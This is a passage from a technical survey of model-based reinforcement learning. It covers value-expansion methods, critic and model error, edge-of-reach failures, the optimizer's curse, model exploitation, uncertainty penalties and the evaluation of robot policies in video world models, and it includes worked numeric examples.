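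Training can also limit error growth directly. Song and Cai penalise large weights, which lowers the model's growth factor, and add a loss on predictions several steps ahead. They also count errors at important items in the network more heavily. Together, these changes stopped the divergence seen in ordinary rollouts and did not reduce one-step accuracy.

However, a stable rollout can still be inaccurate. Suppose a real pole's tilt grows by 10% per step when the policy fails to correct it, but training has constrained the model so that the tilt shrinks by 1% per step. Starting from a tilt of 0.01 radians, the real pole passes 1 radian within 50 steps and falls. In the model, the tilt after 50 steps is 0.006 radians, so the pole never falls and the policy keeps collecting reward.

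## What do experiments on model-based value estimation show?

Most algorithms run the model for only a few steps and use a critic to estimate the remaining value, so errors in the value estimate can come from either one. In simulated tasks, researchers can separate these two sources of error by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which removes all of the model's prediction error. In several such experiments, perfect dynamics helped surprisingly little, and in one setting learning collapsed.

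### The model's part and the critic's part

Let C be the critic, V the policy's true value, and r̂ₖ and ŝₖ the rewards and states in the rollout. The H-step value expansion from a state s₀ is

r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r̂_{H−1} + γᴴ C(ŝ_H)

If the environment, model and policy are deterministic, adding and subtracting γᴴ V(ŝ_H) splits its error exactly in two:

model part = r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r̂_{H−1} + γᴴ V(ŝ_H) − V(s₀)

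critic part = γᴴ (C(ŝ_H) − V(ŝ_H))

The model part is the error that would remain with a perfect critic. Suppose the reward function is known, and the model's error in a single step changes the true value of the next state by at most b. The model part is then at most b(γ + γ² + … + γᴴ). If the critic is wrong by at most c, the critic part is at most γᴴc. For γ = 0.99, the limits are as follows.

| Model steps H | Model part, at most | Critic part, at most |
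|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | c |
| 5 | 4.85b | 0.951c |
| 10 | 9.47b | 0.904c |
| 30 | 25.8b | 0.740c |
| 100 | 62.8b | 0.366c |

Five perfect steps remove only about 5% of the critic's worst-case error. For every H, the two limits add up to less than c only if b is below c(1−γ)/γ, or about 1% of c. The longest rollout has the smallest total limit when b is below this threshold, and using no model has the smallest when b is above it. An intermediate horizon can be best only if the errors vary, for example because the model becomes less accurate as the rollout moves away from the training data.

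The 5% figure understates how much a good model can speed up learning. Algorithms use the expansion as the critic's training target, which usually starts with one recorded real transition, so H = 0 is ordinary critic training. If each round of training replaced the critic's output everywhere with its targets, halving a uniform error at γ = 0.99 would take 69 rounds with one-step targets, but only 12 with targets that add five perfect model steps.

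### Value expansion with a fixed horizon

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018) introduced this use of a model under the name MVE in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For an H-step rollout, they bound the estimate's average squared error by a model term plus a critic term that shrinks by about γ²ᴴ. The critic term depends on the critic's accuracy at the states the rollout reaches, but ordinary training fits the critic to recorded states. If the critic's average squared error is twice as large at the rollout's final states as at the recorded ones, then even with a perfect model and γ = 0.99, the rollout must be 35 steps long before the expansion is more accurate than the original critic.

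Their remedy is to train the critic on the simulated states too, because the expansion will use it on states of that kind. Each state's target comes from the steps that follow it in the rollout.

Adding MVE to DDPG, a model-free algorithm with a critic, made it learn faster in tests on three simulated robots with four random seeds each. The combination also learned faster than a Dyna-like method that stored simulated transitions in a separate buffer. MVE used ten model steps on the cheetah and the swimmer. The walker's model was too inaccurate for that, so MVE used three steps there, and its advantage over DDPG alone shrank.

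Feinberg and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the true simulator on the cheetah, using six seeds. With the extra critic training, longer horizons kept improving performance, though by less and less. Without it, performance got worse beyond a certain horizon. The model error was zero in both cases, so the harm must have come from using the critic in states where it had little training. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the learned model's errors hurt performance. Simulator steps were so slow that they had to cut the training batches from 512 transitions to 32, which rules out a direct comparison with the learned-model runs.

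### Weighting horizons by uncertainty

A fixed horizon is the same for every state, although a model may be reliable in some states and poor in others. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) proposes STEVE, a method that computes the expansion for every horizon up to a maximum and takes a weighted average of the results. STEVE trains four dynamics models, four reward models and four critics, which together give 64 estimates per horizon. Each horizon's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its estimates, so a horizon with a variance of 1 gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 4.

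One test measured value error directly in a chain of 101 states, where a single action always moves one state along. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100. Only one policy is possible, so only the value estimates can change. With a perfect model, both MVE and STEVE needed a fifth as many samples as ordinary critic training. The chain has no discounting, so γᴴ equals 1 and can't explain the gain. The gain probably arises because information about the final reward has to spread backwards along the chain, and a longer target carries it further in one update.

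The researchers then made the model jump to a random state on 10% of steps, which gives a five-step rollout a 41% chance of including at least one jump. MVE's estimates diverged, but STEVE still reached the correct values with about half as many samples as ordinary training needed.

Variance measures how much the networks disagree, which is different from how wrong they are. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the shared error, or bias, and left it out of the weights. If the data for the robot that fails on 0.2% of steps contain no failures, all four dynamics models will probably omit them and agree closely. The weights could then favour long rollouts, where the omission inflates the value most.

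On standard control tasks, STEVE matched or beat both DDPG and MVE. On the most difficult ones, including several simulated humanoids, only STEVE made significant progress within 5 million frames. A version with the same networks but equal weights for all horizons improved quickly at first and then fell behind DDPG, so the weighting was important. That comparison used only two training runs per variant.

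It is less clear how much the model contributed. On most tasks, about half the total weight went to estimates that used at least one model step. On Humanoid, one of the tasks where STEVE did best, that share dropped almost immediately. Averaging four critics may therefore explain some of the gain, and Buckman and colleagues describe no variant that keeps the critics but leaves out the model. But STEVE learned faster on Humanoid when allowed longer rollouts, which suggests that even brief use of the model helped.

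### Values of states that can't occur

In the experiments so far, the critic was inaccurate in unfamiliar states. If the environment can never produce a state, no real experience can correct the critic's estimate of its value. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2020) identifies this as one potential cause of failure in Dyna. Its Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states impairs learning.

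One example is BorderWorld, a grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can't enter the cells along the border. Almost everywhere, the action "west" lowers the agent's x-coordinate by 1. A neural network will probably generalise this to the cells next to the western border and predict that the agent moves into the border, when it actually stays put.

As a made-up example, suppose γ = 0.9, the agent stands beside the wall ten steps from the goal, and the critic starts with a value of 1 for every state. The true value of the agent's state is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Bumping into the wall wastes a step, so the true value of "west" is about 0.35. But the simulated update moves its estimated value towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which makes going west look better than taking the route to the goal. Updates from real bumps lower the estimate, but each simulated update raises it again.

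The damage occurs only when the model and the critic are both wrong. The model's prediction is off by one cell, which would hardly matter if the critic gave the border cell a value similar to its neighbour's. The critic's error would never matter in the environment, because the agent can't reach the border cell.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna:

- **Forward model, one-step updates.** The rollout may wander from the border back into the room, and updating the border states along the way can eventually correct their values.
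- **Forward model, multi-step updates.** Only the real starting state gets an update, so the border values stay wrong.
- **Backward model, one-step updates.** The model predicts which state could have led to a real one. Longer rollouts can pass through the border and return, so a real state may still receive a border state's value.
- **Backward model, multi-step updates.** Every target uses the value of the real state where the backward rollout began.

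With imperfect models, the first three versions failed in BorderWorld and the last did not. Aminmansour and colleagues report the same pattern on three classic benchmarks that were not designed to expose the problem. These results support the hypothesis, but multi-step backward updates also spread reward information quickly, which could account for some of the last version's advantage.

A problem specific to backward models is that the correct prediction changes as the policy learns. If two states lead to the same next state, the likelier predecessor depends on how often the policy visits each. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting the model's training data with a fixed policy.

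### Replacing the model with the simulator

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) asked how much value expansion could gain from better models. They used the simulator in place of a learned model, which could at best match its accuracy. They tested five control tasks, from an inverted pendulum to the half-cheetah, with nine seeds and horizons of up to 30 steps. The underlying algorithm was SAC, a model-free method that trains both a policy and a critic.

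In critic training, the first few steps of expansion usually helped. Performance peaked at five steps or fewer and then levelled off or fell, even with the simulator. At best, perfect dynamics raised final performance by about 20% over both plain SAC and the learned model. On individual tasks, the curves for the simulator and the learned model were often hard to tell apart. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported no clear trend in favour of the simulator. The 20% gain emerged when the researchers pooled the results across tasks.

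They also tried using the expansion to train the policy, which means passing gradients back through the whole rollout. Here the simulator did not improve final performance, and agents with the learned model learned slightly faster. On the half-cheetah, the gradients exploded at horizons of three steps or more with the simulator, but only at 20 or more with the learned model, possibly because networks smooth over contacts that the simulator reproduces as abrupt changes.

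The results on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, were even less favourable. On four games, a model-free algorithm called DQN gained nothing from up to ten steps of perfect simulation, and long rollouts sometimes made its performance worse.

Palenicek and colleagues also compared these results with those of Retrace, which needs no model. Retrace builds multi-step targets from recorded trajectories and reduces the weight of actions that the current policy is less likely to take. On the control tasks it did about as well as the learned model, and with five-step targets it ran up to 15 times faster.

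### Why did the gains fade?

Noise in the targets doesn't explain why the gains fade as rollouts get longer. Longer rollouts do make the targets noisier, because a stochastic policy can follow many different paths. But the gains faded just as quickly with DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, and with SAC when the researchers averaged each critic target over 30 rollouts.

The slow fall of γᴴ at γ = 0.99 doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. Palenicek and colleagues saw the same pattern at every discount factor they tried, although they tested this only on the inverted pendulum, the simplest task. With perfect dynamics, the worst-case critic error falls by 5% after five steps and by 26% after 30, so most of the benefit should come after the fifth step, but in the experiments it came before.

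A better explanation may be that the critic was already nearly right, so perfect dynamics could do little to improve its estimates. The researchers used the simulator to compute targets with different horizons at 25 points during a SAC training run on each task. The average target was roughly the same at every horizon, so they conclude that the critic already captured the true return very well.

The study has limited implications for model error. The researchers say that poor models harm value expansion, and that their result concerns the last step from a decent model to a perfect one. They mainly measured the reward the agents earned, which can stay the same when value estimates are wrong. The tasks are standard benchmarks where the agent keeps collecting data, so real experience regularly corrects the critic. This correction is missing when a model trained without examples of a rare failure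 is used to evaluate a policy before deployment.

The study leaves out Dyna-style methods. Palenicek and colleagues consider it obvious that perfect dynamics would help these methods, because they treat simulated transitions as real data. This fits the experiments by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, in which changes to the model's training fixed five of MBPO's seven failures, although even a perfect model doesn't always make a Dyna-style method succeed.

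### Failure with perfect dynamics

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. These agents usually train on short model rollouts from recorded states, as in MBPO. Many methods also subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, because their designers blame poor results on model error.

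When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics, the methods failed completely on most tasks. If errors in the learned model were the cause of the problem, this change should have solved it. For one method, MOPO, they also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions, and performance broke down as the predictions became more accurate.

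Sims and colleagues trace the failure to states that rollouts can reach only on their last step, which they call edge-of-reach states. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered cells moves at most one cell per step, the dataset covers cells 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps. A rollout can reach cell 15 only on its last step. The critic's value for cell 15 therefore helps set the target for cell 14, but no update starts from cell 15, so nothing corrects that value.

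One wrong value can then grow without limit. Suppose the reward is zero and the network generalises so that its output for cell 15 is always 5% higher than for cell 14. Each update multiplies the value of cell 14 by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so after 100 updates it is 48 times as large. The policy also learns to move towards the overvalued cells, so they appear in the data more often.

Two observations support this account. On one walker dataset, the critic's values grew exponentially. The model's rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain values that large, but they stayed below 10, and with γ = 0.99 rewards below 10 per step can't add up to more than 1,000. In a simpler environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states fixed learning. The researchers' method, RAVL, makes the value estimates themselves more pessimistic, and it still works when the dynamics are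 perfect.

However, the substitution also removed the penalties, because a perfect model has no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties had accidentally kept the values of edge-of-reach states low, which would explain why the methods worked with an imperfect model. Their result shows that the basic procedure can fail without any model error, but it does not show that the errors of learned models are harmless.

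An agent that can act in the environment is partly protected, because once it visits cell 15, that cell is recorded and later rollouts can start from it. This may be why MBPO can do well when the agent keeps collecting data, even though its rollouts are just as short.

### Scoring a policy without a critic

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that other policies collected. The model-based version runs the policy in the model for whole episodes and averages the returns. With γ = 0.99, rewards after 300 steps carry less than 5% of the weight, so an evaluator can leave out the critic. This removes every problem the critic causes, but then nothing limits the error from the model.

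Benchmarks of this kind can measure how close the estimates are to the true returns or how well they rank the policies, and a model can do well on one measure but badly on the other. In Ariq and Ahmad's walking task, the model ranked the policies well although it underestimated their returns. Accurate estimates can also give the wrong ranking. If two policies are worth 80 and 81 and the model scores them at 81 and 80, its estimates are off by little more than 1%, but the worse policy ranks first. An evaluator needs a correct ranking to choose among policies and accurate values to decide whether a robot is safe enough to deploy.

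### Separating model error from critic error

When a critic is involved, using the true dynamics can show how much of a wrong estimate each part causes. The cleanest way is to freeze the policy and the critic and compute three numbers from the same starting state. With invented values, they might be:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| True return, from a full run in the simulator | 80 |
| Five simulator steps, then the critic | 62 |
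| Five learned-model steps, then the critic | 90 |

The first two numbers differ only because of the critic, which makes the estimate 18 too low. Replacing the simulator with the learned model raises the estimate by 28, so the two errors partly cancel and the final estimate is only 10 too high. Correcting the model's error but not the critic's would make the estimate worse, changing its error from +10 to −18.

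The 28 comes partly from the critic, which has to value the state where the model's rollout ends. In BorderWorld, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics would eliminate the impossible state, so this test would attribute the whole error to the model, even though sensible critic values at the border would also have prevented it. The reverse test, keeping the learned model and replacing the critic with true values, can't be done here because an impossible state has no true value.

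Comparisons between whole training runs are harder to interpret because a different model changes the policy, which in turn changes the data and the critic. Switching models can also change other parts of the algorithm, such as the penalties in the offline methods or the batch size in the cheetah experiment. Palenicek and colleagues came closer to the frozen test when they compared simulator-based targets with returns from 300-step simulator runs. Adding the learned model's targets to that comparison would measure how much the model contributes.

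A physical robot has no perfect simulator to switch to. If the evaluated policy has already run on the robot, a recorded trajectory can take the simulator's place, because its rewards and states contain no model error. This works only for states the policy has visited, so it can't reveal errors in the situations an evaluator would most like to test in a model first.

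## What happens when a policy is optimised against the model?

An agent usually searches for the policy or plan with the highest estimated value, and this search favours options that the model overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans with independent random errors, the model overrated the best-looking plan by about 2.5σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. With 1,000 plans the average rises to about 3.2σ, and with a million to about 4.9σ. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

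An overrated plan can still be a good choice. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of σ, about half of the best-looking plan's apparent lead over the average plan is real. With 100 plans, the model overrates the best-looking one by about 1.8σ, but that plan is still about 1.8σ better than average.

An agent can choose a worse plan when its model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 90 familiar plans are each worth 0.5, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.02. Ten unfamiliar plans are each worth 0.4, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the highest score is about 0.55 among the familiar plans and about 0.71 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent picks an unfamiliar plan roughly nine times in ten. Although the model underrates unfamiliar plans as often as it overrates them, the agent picks only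 those that are overrated.

Plans scored by the same model don't have independent errors, because similar plans pass through the same states. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that requires neither independence nor a bell curve. For an agent that picks the best-looking of N plans, it becomes

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ √(N−1)

The gain is the chosen plan's value minus the average value of all N plans, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors across those plans. For 100 plans the limit is almost 10σ, about four times the figure for bell-curve errors.

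The error reaches this limit when the model scores 99 of 100 equally good plans correctly and overrates the other one. If it overrates that plan by 10, the standard deviation of the errors is only about 1, but the search picks that plan every time. A model that misses a rare kind of failure can have errors like this, close to zero for most plans and very large for the few that risk the failure. Bakshi and Bose mainly study errors in learned reward functions, but the bound holds whatever causes the errors in the plans' scores.

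### Exploiting the model

Model exploitation means choosing a policy or plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the idea goes back at least to control research in the 1990s. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues described policies that exploit regions where the model is uncertain. The phrase "model exploitation" caught on after work by Ha and Schmidhuber that year and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

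Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. In some rollouts the agent moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but the same movements did not work in the real game.

A planner uses the model every time it acts, but a policy trained on the model's rollouts may not need the model after training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can retain biases from its simulated experience. The model's errors can therefore affect the policy's behaviour even if the model is removed before deployment.

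### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains policies A and B where A is truly better but B has the higher value under the model. A model that halves every policy's value is therefore not exploitable, because the ranking stays the same.

The paper proves that, on a large enough set of policies, any model that doesn't give every policy the same value either ranks the policies exactly as the environment does or reverses at least one pair. Such a model therefore can't rate some unequal policies as equal without also getting a pair backwards. A set is large enough if it contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different.

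The proof compares how the true value and the model's value change as the policy changes. Suppose a policy has two adjustable action probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, the true value rises by 3 per unit of p and 4 per unit of q, while the model's value rises by 4 and 3. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 then reduces the true value by 0.01 and increases the model's value by 0.01. Such a change exists whenever the two sets of slopes are not proportional. If they are proportional, with a positive factor, throughout even a small region of policies, the model must rank all policies correctly.

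The theorem also covers sets that contain only near-optimal policies or only almost deterministic ones, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't prevent reversals. But it sets no minimum size for the reversals and doesn't show that an optimiser will encounter them. The paper describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern in practice. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions.

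An evaluator who compares a handful of finished agents has a small policy set, where the theorem doesn't apply. Reversals can still happen there, as they did for roughly one pair in ten in Ariq and Ahmad's walking task. The paper finds no general condition that guarantees a coarse but consistent model for a small set, although a similar guarantee exists for reward functions. However, its counterexample is harmless because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly. One policy always earns the reward, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the two states.

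Another example from the paper shows that a model with large errors can still rank policies correctly. The model gives 70% weight to the true transition probabilities of a three-state environment and 30% to uniform noise. It misplaces up to 14% of the probability in a single step, but it correctly ranks every policy in a family where one number sets the action probabilities in all three states.

### A safe horizon

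To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, the paper adds a tolerance ε. A reversal now counts only if A is truly better by more than ε and the model rates B higher by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any state and action. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1,

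H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11

which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.91. The largest possible value is then 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of it. To keep the same tolerance at γ = 0.99, the model could misplace at most about 0.01% of the probability.

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If the model ranks policy A above policy B by more than ε, but B's true value is higher by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. This reversal can't happen if the lemma limits the error on every policy to ε.

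A longer horizon would not be safe in general, as a variant of the 1% leak shows. In the good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, one action always stays and the other has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end with no reward. The model swaps the two actions' effects. With γ = 0.99, it therefore values always taking the leaky action at 100 and always taking the safe one at 50.3. An agent that trusts the model chooses the leaky action and receives 50.3 on average, instead of the 100 the model predicted.

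The safe horizon is hard to use because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, which nobody can measure for a large learned model. For a model that predicts a single, slightly wrong next state, δ is 1 and the formula allows an effective horizon of only 1 + ε, or two steps when ε = 1. A short horizon also makes the agent largely ignore distant rewards. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away has less than 1% of its original weight.

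### Predicted and actual returns

Researchers can measure exploitation more directly by comparing the return a model predicts for a chosen plan with the return the agent receives. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) makes this comparison for a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. Four planners searched for plans using models learned from a fixed dataset. Two sampled many plans, one improved a single plan using the model's gradients, and one used gradients to improve the result of a small sampled search.

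| Planning horizon | Predicted minus received return, range across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

All four planners were too optimistic by similar amounts, and Younger found no evidence that the planner combining both methods exploited the model more than sampling did. However, those amounts were large compared with the average return over a whole episode, which was usually between about 0.4 and 2.6.

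Younger attributes the optimism to the critic, which estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. The critic's training loss weights underestimates at 0.7 and overestimates at 0.3, so that its estimates reflect the better actions in the data. A critic trained this way would overrate many plans even without a search. Since all four planners search, the comparison doesn't show how much selection contributes to the gap. Measuring that would require using the same model and critic to score a plan chosen without optimisation.

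The comparison also mostly leaves out the plans that led to collisions, because episodes end at the first collision and the comparison excludes the last 299 steps of every episode. The exclusion was meant to give little weight to the rewards missing after an episode ends. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 m, about two thirds of collisions happened in the first 300 steps.

Younger's safety results are better evidence against exploitation. The model also predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners search for plans that meet a safety condition based on that distance. When a plan from the combined planner met the condition, a collision followed within the planning horizon about 0.04% of the time, compared with 3% when the plan failed the condition. For every planner, at least 93% of collisions came after a plan that failed the condition. If the search were exploiting errors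 in predicted safety, many more collisions should have followed plans that met the condition.

On the easier of two tasks, Younger gave each sampling planner 128 times as many candidate plans, with mixed results. One planner's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while its collision rate barely changed. The other's return fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.94, and its collision rate rose from 18% to 26%. With about 120 episodes per setting, that increase could be due to chance.

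Bakshi and Bose tested how far errors in the dynamics reduce the benefit of planning. Their planner started from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, then searched among noisy variations of that policy's plan. It scored plans with the true reward function, either in the simulator or in an ensemble of five learned dynamics models.

| Task | Imitated policy | Search in the simulator | Search in the learned models |
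|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 412 | 980 | 688 |
| Opening a drawer | 898 | 1,090 | 1,013 |

Errors in the learned dynamics removed about half of the gain from planning on the half-cheetah and about 40% on the drawer, but even a hard search improved on the imitated policy. When the planner instead used a reward function learned from comparisons between pairs of recordings, searching harder in the learned dynamics lowered the return from 377 to 255 on the half-cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The reward errors were therefore more harmful than the dynamics errors in these tests. The plans were only 20 steps long and centred on a policy learned from the data, which probably limited the planner's opportunities to exploit errors in the dynamics.

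Planning also raised real returns in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026). The planner takes a few plans from a learned policy and improves them by gradient ascent through the model. On a simulated humanoid reaching task, the policy alone scored 2,117 and the planner scored 4,348. Across 24 tasks, the planner's average normalised score was 20.5% higher than that of BMPC, the agent whose policy and model it used.

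The planner did very little search each time it acted, considering five candidates, looking three steps ahead and taking one gradient step per candidate. More gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance in some environments. Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason, particularly when the planner looks further ahead than the model was trained to predict.

### Penalising disagreement

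The main defence against exploitation is to make the agent avoid places where the model is uncertain. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, meaning several models fitted to the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to generalise differently where data are scarce. The agent then maximises a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

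where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed dataset, uses a penalty of this kind. MOReL, from the same year, instead sends the agent to a state it can't leave when it tries a highly uncertain transition. MACURA, the 2024 method that varies the length of MBPO's rollouts, stops them where the model seems untrustworthy.

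The value-error identity shows when a penalty is large enough to prevent overestimating a policy's value. Suppose the predicted rewards are right apart from the penalty λu. Each visit to a state and action then contributes γe − λu to the value error, where e is the value-relevant error. If λu is at least γe at every state and action the policy visits in the environment, the penalised value can't exceed the true value. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest penalised value will then earn at least that value on average.

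In the example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, a penalty of 1.5 standard deviations subtracts 0.03 from each familiar plan's score and 0.3 from each unfamiliar one's. The best familiar plan now scores about 0.52 on average and the best unfamiliar plan about 0.41, so the agent usually makes the right choice. A stronger penalty would also steer it away from unfamiliar plans that really are better. An agent that can't act in the environment can't directly test whether λ is too large or too small.

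### Disagreement about states and errors in value

A penalty on disagreement between models about next states may not match the size of the errors that affect value. If a television in the background shows static, the models may disagree about every pixel on its screen. The penalty then keeps the agent out of the room, although the static has no effect on value. If every model omits the same rare failure, as could happen with STEVE, the penalty is zero no matter how much the failure affects value.

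Disagreement can also be equally large in directions that affect value very differently. In the earlier example of a robot on a ledge, two models whose predictions are 2 cm apart incur the same penalty whether they differ towards the drop or along the path, although a difference towards the drop changes the value 100 times as much.

An obvious alternative is to penalise disagreement about value. Spieler and Behnke use several critics and calculate

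u = (average of the critics' estimates) × (their standard deviation)

then subtract 0.01 × u at each planned step. Removing this penalty changed the results as follows.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up, return | 596 | 583 |
| Humanoid running, return | 531 | 524 |
| Humanoid reaching, return | 4,348 | 4,239 |
| Button press, success rate | 0.67 | 1.00 |

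With three training runs per task, these differences could easily be due to chance. Spieler and Behnke think the benefit was small because BMPC's value estimates were already fairly accurate. They found the penalty more important when they also used their planner during training. But when they added the penalty to TD-MPC2, a related agent with its own planner, average performance fell in all three groups of tasks.

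Multiplying by the average also makes the penalty grow with the square of the values. If the critics' standard deviation stays at 5% of their average, the penalty is 0.5% of the value when the average is 10, but 5% when it is 100. If the average is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for disagreement. These agents have only one dynamics model, so disagreement between the critics doesn't measure uncertainty about what happens next. If the model wrongly predicts that a jump will end in a familiar, safe state, the critics may agree on that state's value and the penalty will be close to zero.

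STEVE's variance reflects both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't capture errors that all the networks share. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments with learned reward functions, an ensemble's disagreement understated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8. They explain that networks trained on the same labels share mistakes, and dynamics models trained on the same transitions could do so too.

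How well a penalty worked depended on the kind of error. Bakshi and Bose subtracted one standard deviation from the ensemble's average reward and searched hard for plans to open a drawer. With rewards learned from 500 synthetic labels, the return was 801, compared with 504 for a single reward function, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, the return was 261, compared with 216, and the drawer opened in one of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the search in the first case reached states that the networks overrated and disagreed about, while in the second it followed errors that the networks agreed on.

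As the edge-of-reach experiments suggest, a penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to model error.

### Checking the plans that the search considers

Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to how exploitable a learned score is. One of Bakshi and Bose's reward functions for the drawer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but among the planner's candidate plans, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. For a hopping robot, the correlation between predicted and true rewards was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 among the planner's candidates.

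They therefore tested the scores on 100 pairs of candidate plans and used the result to decide how hard to search. If the scores don't order the pairs better than chance, the planner averages the candidates instead of searching. On the drawer and a plate-sliding task, this rule kept 86–94% of the imitated policy's return. An ordinary hard search with the same reward functions kept about 68% on the drawer and 32% on the plate. The rule limited losses on those tasks but produced no gains, and on the half-cheetah it earned 357, less than the imitated policy's 412.

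The rule also depends on correct rankings of the pairs. Bakshi and Bose mostly used true returns from the simulator, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward function and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With a second person's rankings, it searched much less and opened the drawer every time. To run the same kind of test on a dynamics model, an evaluator would have to execute some of the planner's candidate plans in the environment.

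Training the model on data from the planner's own behaviour can correct the errors that the planner exploits. Bakshi and Bose took half of their 500 labels for the drawer from episodes that the planner had produced with an earlier reward function. The return from a hard search rose from 504 to 834. With the ensemble penalty, it reached 975, above the imitated policy's 898. An agent that keeps acting in the environment collects such data automatically. One round of correction may not be enough, because after retraining the search may find a different plan whose return the model overestimates.

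## Do video world models misjudge the policies they are used to score?

Since 2025, several research groups have scored robot policies inside video world models, which generate the camera images that a robot's actions should lead to. Each rollout starts from the first camera images of a scene, and the policy then reacts to the images the model generates.

After each rollout, a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The share of successes over many starting scenes is the policy's estimated success rate. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, this rate also estimates the policy's value. The procedure needs no critic, so errors come from the world model, the judge or the limited number of trials.

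*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists WorldGym, WorldEval and dWorldEval among the systems that use generated video to estimate and compare policies' performance. It also mentions GigaWorld-1, which studies how a model's architecture affects its usefulness for evaluation over long rollouts.

In some tests, researchers record the policy's actions in the environment and replay them in the model, so the policy never reacts to a generated image. This tests the model's predictions on their own, but it can't replace trials in the environment, because the recorded actions come from those trials.

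### Ranking, success rates and failures

A model can rank policies well while underestimating all of them, as happened in Ariq and Ahmad's walking task. This is possible even when the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is perfect. If four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real attempts and the model halves each rate, the rank and Pearson correlations are both 1, but the model's estimates are too low by an average of 25 percentage points.

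A world model can predict a policy's success rate exactly and still be wrong about how the policy fails. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot collecting a cloth. In the environment it grasps the cloth and drops it, but in the model it tries to grasp the basket. Both attempts fail, so the success rate is unaffected, but a developer relying on the model would work on the wrong problem.

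A correlation also depends on which policies the evaluator compares. Suppose the model's errors are independent of the true success rates and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation is about 0.97 if the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only about 0.51 if their standard deviation is 3 points. A high correlation across very different policies is therefore weak evidence that the model can correctly rank two similar versions of one policy.

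### Tests against real robots

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data and used it to score eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Each version acted in the model for eight seconds in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the videos. The model ranked the versions accurately, and its estimated success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

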